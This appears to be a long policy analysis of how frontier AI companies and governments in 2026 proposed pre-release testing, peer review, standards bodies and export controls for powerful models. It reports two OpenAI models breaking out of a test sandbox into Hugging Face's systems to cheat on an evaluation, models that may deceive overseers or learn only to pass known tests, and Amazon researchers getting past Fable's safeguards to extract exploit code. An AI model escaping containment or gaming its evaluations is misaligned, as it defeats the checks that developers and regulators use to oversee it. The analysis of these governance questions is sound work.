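But a checkpoint shows only the minimum that the finished model will be able to do. Developers often improve a model's skill at long tasks, including hacking, late in training by rewarding it for solving practice problems. The software that lets a model use tools and act on its own increases that skill further. A checkpoint might fail at a 30-step attack that the finished model can complete. Testers also can't measure safeguards that the company hasn't built yet, or tell from an early copy whether the final model will deceive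 its overseers. Testing either requires a version very close to the one customers will get. Zuckerberg does not specify how late the last checkpoint would come.

Access during training has one advantage over the three rival companies' plans, because it could begin before a developer starts using a model internally. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in July two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. A check at release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident. Congress could require both forms of access.

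Meta also accepts that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, should not decide alone on releases. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria and review whether each model meets them, and Zuckerberg would like to see an industry-wide version. However, this is an internal check at a company Zuckerberg controls. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' policy statements and found no reference to external audits in Meta's.

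The position suits Meta's business. The company earns most of its money from advertising and plans to offer AI free or cheaply to billions of people, so it gains from quick, wide release. It is also publishing models again, starting with Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg was already warning about concentrated power in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), so he did not invent the argument for this dispute. But that argument is now harder to defend. A Meta model hacked another company days before his essay came out, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

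### Musk would have rivals test one another

Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, proposed in a July interview with *The Economist* that competitors have access to each new model for a week or two before its release. The government would intervene only if a company reported a security problem that the developer was not addressing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk doubted an official without deep technical knowledge could judge "whether something should be released or not".

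Musk gave more detail at a conference on 15 September. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a developer would open its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, to its competitors before launch. Each competitor would run its own safety tests and warn of any problem it found. Musk argued that companies should not judge the safety of their own models, and that a model tuned to a known set of tests may have learned only how to pass them. Several teams with different tests would be harder to satisfy. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

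Rival developers have the skill and hardware to test one another's models before release, and little reason to judge them leniently. This would be new, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that xAI has not joined, share information about threats but not unreleased models.

A rival gains from delaying a competitor's launch, and two companies that test each other's models may find it convenient to be lenient. An API normally gives access to a model with its safeguards on, so the developer would also have to remove them before rivals could test for dangerous abilities. Musk expects companies to check the logs for theft. That might catch a tester that sent huge numbers of requests to train its own model on the answers, but it would not stop a rival from learning what the new model could do. A developer could also release a model that failed its rivals' tests. Miranda Bogen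 of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers need the support of other tools, including measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems they find.

Musk cites the American film-rating system, which the studios created to keep government censors away, as a precedent. But a separate board rates the films, rather than the studios rating one another's, so the example fits Hassabis's standards body better than Musk's own plan. Musk does not seem to see the two as opposed. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reported that he publicly endorsed the Hassabis proposal in July. In September he also accepted that Congress might eventually set up a regulator, though he objects mainly to waiting for one.

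xAI has accepted some government testing in practice, through the agreement it signed with CAISI in May 2026. Like its main competitors, it sells access to closed models. Under Musk's plan it would get an early look at theirs and have to give them one at its own.

### The open-weight objection

Much of the remaining opposition concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, alter and run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. When the government objected to Anthropic's Fable in June, Anthropic withdrew the model, then brought it back in July. If Anthropic had published the weights, copies would have stayed in circulation. The developer of an open model also cannot cut off a dangerous user or impose a better filter later, and users can retrain the model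 to stop refusing requests.

A test before release therefore matters more for an open model, and is harder to pass. Suppose two models could both give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The closed one passes because its filters hold up under attack, but the open one fails because testers have to assume that someone will remove its filters. The same rule has in effect allowed one kind of business and blocked the other. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules which penalise open models would favour closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

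Blocking a dangerous American model protects few people if an equally dangerous foreign one is already free to download. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached frontier-level performance in July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). An American regulator could stop cloud companies in the United States from hosting such a model, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. This argument doesn't apply to the first model with a new and dangerous capability, which is the one testing before release is most needed to catch.

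Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry open letter dated 24 July, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories admit that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can examine and repair open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

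The letter takes no position on mandatory testing. It praises evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is hard to reconcile with blocking a model because of a test result. Several companies signed the letter and still supported testing.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, leaders in closed models, were missing and had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google soon signed, and by 27 July Anthropic was the only major holdout, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). Amazon, SpaceX, Cohere and Mistral also signed, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than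 270 companies and organisations as signatories.

Google and OpenAI can defend both positions if they think open models should face the same tests as closed ones, as Hassabis has proposed. The letter does not settle the difficult question of how much credit testers should give to safeguards that users can remove. Signing required little sacrifice from the two companies, because their most capable models are closed and the open ones they publish are smaller. That is a reason to give their signatures less weight, but it doesn't show that the companies were insincere.

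### Microsoft wants assessment and clearer rules

In 2023 Microsoft asked for heavier regulation than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google now propose in their policy papers. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, its blueprint called for a new regulator to license the deployment of highly capable models and the data centres that trained them. Developers would have had to give notice of large training runs. For AI that controlled critical infrastructure, Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) also called for compulsory "safety brakes", regular testing by the operator and deployment only in licensed data centres.

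Pielemeier and colleagues still use the blueprint as their source for Microsoft's position, but it is three years old and is weak evidence of what the company would support today. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a more recent interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that frontier models need assessment before release and that the government was right to act on the security concern about Fable. But he said export controls were the only tool it had, and the result was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He wanted the government to have enough power to do what was necessary without being heavy-handed.

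Smith supported testing before release but did not specify who should run the tests or whether a bad result should block a model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined Musk in endorsing Hassabis's proposal, which suggests that the company could accept an industry-funded standards body. Microsoft has also signed testing agreements with the American and British governments.

Microsoft's cloud business helps explain why it cares so much about clear rules. Smith told Nolan that foreign customers "will not buy what we have to sell" unless they trust that the supply will continue. Those customers could plan around a published test with a fixed timetable more easily than around a sudden export order. They would worry about supply again if a regulator could recall models already in use, so Microsoft has commercial reasons to want a law, but a restrained one.

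### Amazon and Nvidia have said less

Neither Amazon nor Nvidia appears to have taken a public position on mandatory testing. Both signed the open-weights letter, which shows that they oppose early restrictions on open models but not whether they would accept a mandatory test for the few most capable ones.

Amazon rents out computing power, sells other developers' models and builds its own. It is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials said they restricted Fable after Amazon allegedly found a way past its safeguards and Anthropic refused to fix the problem before release. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that the same method worked on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the officials' account is right, the episode resembled Musk's peer review, but with government enforcement. No published standard defined how serious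 a flaw had to be to justify restrictions or how Anthropic could contest the finding.

Nvidia sells chips to developers of both open and closed models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Nvidia has more potential customers when more companies run models on their own machines, so a rule that left AI to a few closed developers could shrink its market. But those developers would still need chips to train and test their models, and a review of a handful of frontier releases would probably do Nvidia little harm.

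### Smaller developers object to who writes the rules

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells AI models to businesses and governments. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued in September that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be left in charge of making AI safe, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). The company used the same complaint as the title of a post, Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*

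This is an objection to self-regulation more than to testing. It applies most strongly to Google's industry-funded FARO, and also to the early stage of Hassabis's standards body. It applies less to OpenAI's proposal because a government office would run the main test.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the complaint because it sells an alternative to the American companies. Gomez has called renting AI from foreign providers a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). But the June order against Anthropic did cut off customers around the world, so customers have reason to worry about depending on decisions made in Washington.

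The cost of testing for a small developer depends largely on the threshold. Anthropic's financial threshold would exempt most start-ups, but Hassabis would make no allowance for a company's size. A small company with a highly capable model would need staff to deal with the testers and enough money to keep operating until the result came. A large rival could bear both costs more easily.

Mistral, the best-known French developer, is in a similar position. It signed the July letter, endorsing the warning against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", but this is not a position on testing. Mistral already operates under the EU's AI Act, so an American requirement would add a second set of rules for any model it sold in both markets.

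### Chinese developers have made promises at home and abroad

Leading Chinese developers appear to have said little in public about the American proposals, though they are familiar with checks before release. Since 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of this review concerns political and other prohibited content.

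Some Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. In May 2024, Zhipu AI joined Western companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge that covered red teaming. Unlike Musk's plan, neither promise gives foreign competitors a right to test an unreleased model.

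The Commerce Department had just forced a model off the market over a cyber risk, so it would be unlikely to let Chinese engineers probe American models before release. Beijing would have similar worries about its own companies' models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that Musk made his appeal a week before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet, and that experts thought a sweeping AI deal at that meeting unlikely.

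## Why do competing developers propose similar rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell to the same customers, so a rule that delays one company's release helps the other two. Yet all three published plans for outside scrutiny of frontier models between 2 June and 14 July 2026. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found that their leaders also agreed that the rules should cover only the few most capable models and that the United States should lead, and all cited cyberattacks and biological weapons as risks. Hassabis told Axios that "this is where the industry needs to go" and that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed.

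Five explanations are plausible. The companies may have seen the same danger, copied the same documents or feared the same officials. Each may want to be careful but be unable to unless its competitors are too. They may also want to burden smaller companies. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things about when the proposals appeared, what they contain and who supports them.

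### Models that find software flaws

If the companies proposed similar rules because they saw a common danger, their proposals should have come after that danger appeared, and people with nothing to gain from regulation should have changed their minds too.

The timing of the proposals is consistent with developers responding to the same advances in AI. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. On its summary page, Anthropic reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and cites this as a reason that laws requiring only transparency are no longer enough. Google also cites recent advances in cybersecurity and biology in its June paper. In its blueprint, OpenAI also cites early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

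The Trump administration's change of position is better evidence, because the administration had no product to promote. On its first day, it rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. Axios describes its approach as laissez-faire until the "Mythos scare". By the end of June, the administration had restricted models from two companies.

But Meta had the same evidence, and Zuckerberg concluded that wide release was safer. Anthropic had also asked for regulation for several years before Mythos, so Mythos can explain only why it now asks for more. A model that finds flaws in browsers is a good reason to test for hacking skills before release, but it doesn't settle whether a federal agency or an industry-funded body should do the testing, or whether a bad result should block a model's release.

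Much of the evidence also came from companies that benefit from a reputation for powerful models. When Anthropic published its plan, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would call the frightening scenarios a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why officials who disliked regulation acted on the danger even though this meant compromising their own policy somewhat.

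### Common templates and people

The best sign of copying is agreement on details that the danger does not determine, such as the revenue at which to start regulating a company. California's SB 53 uses $500 million for its heavier duties, and Anthropic's framework uses the same figure, although Anthropic would count only revenue from AI. Anthropic also recommends California's definition of catastrophic risk. Google took its placeholder of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from existing regulations. OpenAI would build federal law on the three state laws. It argued in July that the size and influence of those states would make a single national system easier to establish.

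The state laws draw much of their content from the companies' own practices. Google notes that most frontier developers already had safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 then made mandatory. A developer that borrows from SB 53 is therefore partly borrowing from its own industry. The companies also learn similar methods from the same outside evaluators, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

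People have also carried ideas between companies. Amodei and Clark both worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Amanda Askell was at OpenAI when she, Brundage and Hadfield wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a responsible developer must be willing to delay a release until it has established that the system is safe. She later joined Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, now runs Microsoft's AI division and has endorsed the Hassabis plan.

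The plans differ where the companies had no template to copy, as expected if templates explain the similarities. No American law specifies who must test a model before release or what should follow from a bad result, and the companies looked to different industries for answers. Amodei drew on aviation, while Google and Hassabis drew on stockbroking. OpenAI proposed an expert office without a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls Anthropic's answer on blocking power "sharply different" from OpenAI's.

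Templates therefore explain the form of the plans well, but not why a company would want its voluntary practice to become law, since it could continue the practice without a law.

### A patchwork of state laws

A company that worries about 50 different state laws would likely ask Congress to preempt them. OpenAI and Google want a federal framework to take the lead, and OpenAI explicitly asks for preemption. But the three existing state laws follow much the same template, so state requirements don't yet differ much. Anthropic would let states keep their laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

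A company could also ask for federal preemption without offering any testing in return. Fear of differing state laws may explain why OpenAI would accept a mandatory federal test in exchange for a single set of rules, but it explains very little about Anthropic's position.

### How the government held back Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The federal government soon gave the companies a more urgent reason to want a law. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners, who would use it to defend software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch,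 and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

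Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters to stop semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers. But a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

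Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. When prompted, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit. If those results are right, the order kept from the public something that an attacker could easily get elsewhere, but Anthropic has the most to gain from that finding.

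Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release".

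The retaliation theory weakened two weeks later, when the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release.

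OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the launch. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). About 20 companies got access on 26 June. The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

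OpenAI's own tests had put the strongest version, Sol, below the "critical" level for cyberattack in the company's safety framework. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The framework gave OpenAI no reason to withhold the model, but the government asked it to do so.

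Both restrictions ended within a few weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) described. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

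Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had voluntarily accepted government testing for nearly two years. Under pressure, it now also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

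In OpenAI's case, CAISI ran further tests while the company kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the public could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

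### Did the interventions cause the plans?

Both companies responded by asking for a regular procedure. Anthropic wanted any power to block models to come from "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI wrote that government approval of this kind should not become the "long-term default". Neither objected to government testing itself. The government had helped test Fable before its launch but still forced it offline three days after release, so testing without an agreed standard gave Anthropic little protection.

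The problem continued after July. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026).

But the dates limit how much the interventions can explain. OpenAI published its blueprint ten days before the Anthropic order, and Anthropic published its framework two days before. Only Google's paper of 25 June, Altman's article of 1 July and the Hassabis essay of 14 July came afterwards. Google's paper appeared only 13 days after the order, which is little time for a company of that size to write and approve a policy.

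The earlier plans could still reflect a fear of arbitrary treatment. Anthropic's framework suggests that no developer should suffer for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities or test results, a natural request from a company that had been in dispute with the Pentagon since February. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had also been in talks with officials before the order, so they knew some form of federal review was coming.

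If the companies mainly wanted protection from sudden orders, we would expect them to have also asked Congress to limit the power to issue such orders. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that a new law would achieve little if the administration kept its unrestricted export-control authority. They wrote the commentary for Brookings, which receives money from Google. Anthropic's suggested safeguards apply only to the agency that would enforce its framework. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for stronger export controls on chips. Google's testing plan, published while Fable was still offline, would not limit these powers either.

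### A game between two laboratories

Another possibility is that each company would prefer to test carefully but fears losing ground to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose either to test a new model thoroughly and fix the problems they find, or to skip this and release it sooner. The numbers below are invented profits, with A's listed first.

| | B tests | B skips |
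|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A skips** | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

If developer B tests, developer A earns 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 3 by testing and 6 by skipping. A therefore earns more by skipping whether or not B tests, and the same is true for B. They both skip and earn 6 each, although each would earn 8 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, one kind of collective-action problem.

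A penalty for skipping can solve it, but only if it is large enough.

| Penalty for skipping | If the rival tests | If the rival skips | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test 8, skip 10 | Test 3, skip 6 | Skip |
| 2.5 | Test 8, skip 7.5 | Test 3, skip 3.5 | Whatever the rival does |
| 4 | Test 8, skip 6 | Test 3, skip 2 | Test |

If the penalty is above 3, each laboratory does better by testing, whatever the other does. If it is below 2, skipping the test is always better. Between 2 and 3, each laboratory should test only if it is confident enough that the other will. At 2.5, for example, A should test if it thinks B is more likely than not to test, but at 2.1 it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure.

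The likelihood of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a fine of 6 becomes an expected fine of only 1.5, so both laboratories would still skip testing. If one unit of profit stood for $100 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be 0.01. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Google and Hassabis take as their model, may have the same problem. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026), FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett complains that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

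### Does the game describe the real companies?

The companies describe their situation in similar terms. Hassabis warned that a commercial and geopolitical race was making AI more dangerous, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Google writes that its proposed regulator could address "coordination problems". After Fable's return, Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI's representatives said in September that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

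Askell and colleagues made this argument in 2019 and identified five conditions that make cooperation easier. Four match numbers in the game: companies cooperate more readily when they gain a lot from all being careful (the 8), lose little if they are careful alone (the 3), gain little by cheating (the 10), and suffer badly if everyone cheats (the 6). The fifth is trust that the other companies will be careful. A penalty reduces the gain from cheating, and an outside evaluator can increase trust by showing each company what the others have done.

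*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier, bleaker model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and only the first to finish wins. The danger can grow as more teams join and as they become more hostile to one another, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that sees a close rival has more reason to sacrifice safety. OpenAI, by contrast, warns in its blueprint that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition. Both could be right, because news that a rival is close behind encourages haste, while proof that the rival is also testing makes it easier to wait.

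The assumption of a single winner does not fit the market of 2026. GPT-5.6 was close to Mythos 5 in cyber capability, Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July, and Anthropic remained a leading developer after losing its best models for almost three weeks. Askell and colleagues assume only a moderate advantage from being first, and they admit that even this may be wrong, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If skipping testing while its rival tested brought a laboratory 7 instead of 10, it would prefer to test whenever its rival did. It would then need reliable information about the rival more than a penalty.

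The game also has only one round, while real companies release new models every few months. Suppose each company tests until the other skips testing, and then never tests again. A company that skips first gains 2 on the current release (10 instead of 8) but loses 2 on every later one (6 instead of 8). It has no reason to skip first if it cares at least as much about all its later releases together as about the current one. Again, this works only if each company can see whether the other has tested.

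*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs. It accepts that the usual case for racing towards artificial general intelligence is structured as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is too risky to be in the racer's own interest. In the game, this would mean lower profits from skipping tests. If they fell from 10 to 7 and from 6 to 2, testing would be better in every case and nobody would need a law. But the victims of an attack with an AI model would mostly be outsiders, and, as Askell and colleagues point out, companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to others.

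Experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and higher immediate rewards but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The study attributes unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, as well as to the participants' appetite for risk. But the participants were playing an abstract game, without the customers, lawyers and reputations that companies have.

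The companies do not always behave as the game predicts. They submitted models to CAISI before any law required it. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch, and OpenAI says it recently paused training of its most advanced models. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-seeking only to examine a worst case, and do not find that assumption plausible. In practice, a company decides how much to test, and competition may reduce testing without eliminating it.

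Another difficulty is that companies in this game should want a penalty, but penalties are the weakest part of their plans. OpenAI's plan would require every company to take the test but let each one ignore the result, so a developer that spent a month fixing its model could still lose customers to one that launched at once. Google's near-term plan specifies no penalty. Anthropic's plan would increase fines with a company's worldwide revenue, which is closer to what the game requires, but it makes the power to block models optional. Only the proposal in Amodei's essay and the second stage of the Hassabis plan would prevent a company from profiting by releasing a model that had failed.

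### An advantage over smaller rivals

A less flattering explanation is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep newcomers out. A few companies gain a great deal and lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to fight it.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might support a rule that costs it money. The company can still gain overall if the rule costs its competitors more and so lets the company charge higher prices or win more customers.

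In the two-laboratory example, suppose both laboratories test and earn 8 each. A smaller company is considering entering the market, where it would earn 0.8 and reduce each laboratory's earnings by 1.2 through added competition. Now suppose a law imposes a fixed cost of 1 on every developer for evaluators, lawyers and staff.

- With no law, the small company enters, and each laboratory earns 6.8.
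- With the law, the small company would lose 0.2, so it stays out. Each laboratory pays the cost of 1 and earns 7.
- If the law exempts small companies, the newcomer enters without paying. Each laboratory pays the cost, faces the competition and earns 5.8.

A selfish laboratory would therefore support the law if it left out the exemption, but otherwise oppose it. It would also oppose the law if the newcomer posed little threat. If entry reduced each laboratory's earnings by only 0.5, both would earn 7.5 without the law and 7 with it.

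David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Kahn reported in June. Axios noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle with one.

Anthropic's proposed thresholds for revenue and research spending are the best reply. A start-up below both would pay nothing, as in the third case above. Anthropic also proposes that the government could assign evaluators at random so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Large developers would bear most of the cost of these measures.

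The reply is weaker for well-funded challengers, the companies most likely to threaten the leaders. A challenger that spent $1 billion a year on research would have to comply even if it had hardly any revenue. The exemption is also mainly Anthropic's proposal. Google and Hassabis would make no allowance for a company's size, and OpenAI says the law shouldn't lock in "today's industry structure" but gives no threshold for its main test.

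Sacks's later comments are hard to reconcile with the original charge. According to Kahn, Sacks said in July that the Hassabis plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation. That plan has no exemption for small companies, and the leading laboratories would fund the regulator, so under capture theory it should be more worrying than Anthropic's framework.

The companies could gain in other ways. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, linked their warnings to the midterm elections and to their plans to go public, where a reputation for caution could help. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. Gondwe makes a related criticism of Google, which wants a new regulator for frontier dangers but would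 leave most everyday uses of AI to existing law. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That weakens the suggestion that it adopted the position for its share sale, but does not rule out that it was seeking an advantage throughout that time.

Selfish and sincere supporters can want the same law. Bruce Yandle made this point in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. An AI company may likewise have a safety team that fears a catastrophe and a sales team that would like fewer competitors.

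### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans predate the June order, so it cannot have caused them, although it gave both companies a stronger reason to press for a law and may have influenced what Google and Altman published later. The shared thresholds and definitions probably did not come from independent work, since separate studies of the same danger would be unlikely to arrive at the same revenue figure.

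The effect of the danger is much harder to separate from the effect of the government's reaction to it, because Mythos alarmed the companies and Washington in the same months. A developer that began asking for tests in June may have feared what the new models could do, what officials would do about them, or both. Meta's dissent shows that neither pressure persuaded every developer.

The collective-action and capture explanations are also difficult to tell apart, because both predict that a company will support a costly rule if its competitors have to follow it. They differ on penalties and the treatment of small companies. A company that wants to escape a race needs penalties large enough to restrain its biggest rivals and has little reason to burden small ones, while a company that wants protection from newcomers needs a cost that small firms can't avoid and would prefer weak penalties for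 itself. By that test, Anthropic's framework fits the collective-action explanation best, though less well if lawmakers drop its optional blocking power. Google's near-term plan has no exemption for small companies and no stated penalty, so capture is harder to rule out. OpenAI's blueprint is hard to classify because the company hasn't said which models its mandatory test would cover.

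## How have the stated positions changed since 2023, and did rivalry move them?

If competition decides what AI companies ask of lawmakers, their requests should change when their market position does. The record since 2023 is enough for a rough check, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each told Washington what they wanted several times, under two presidents and while the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

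### OpenAI dropped licensing, then accepted compulsory tests

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules the witnesses would write, Altman said he would first create a federal body to license the development of models above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also asked for independent audits and for "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", according to HYGO News' transcript of a video clip, *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* also reported that he proposed licensing and testing before release.

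These rules would have been easier for OpenAI to meet than for a newcomer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI had already spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. The company had also let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examine the model's ability to act autonomously.

OpenAI's March 2025 proposal for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asked for much lighter oversight. Companies would voluntarily share models with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws in return. OpenAI cited a cheap and capable reasoning model, released that January by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrowing.

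Altman gave his best-known answer to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He then talked mostly about other obstacles, such as limits on training data and on building chip factories, and worried about "standards being set too early".

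Cruz's question was loaded by the term "heavy-handed", and EU law does not in fact require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. He also asked about approval rather than testing. Lima-Strong's introduction to the transcript overstates Altman's answer by describing it as opposition to any rule that makes developers vet their systems before release. Minutes later, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said no, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

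Even on this fairer reading, Altman's position had changed a lot. The licence for capable models that he had proposed two years earlier is a form of prior approval, and he made no exception for it. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

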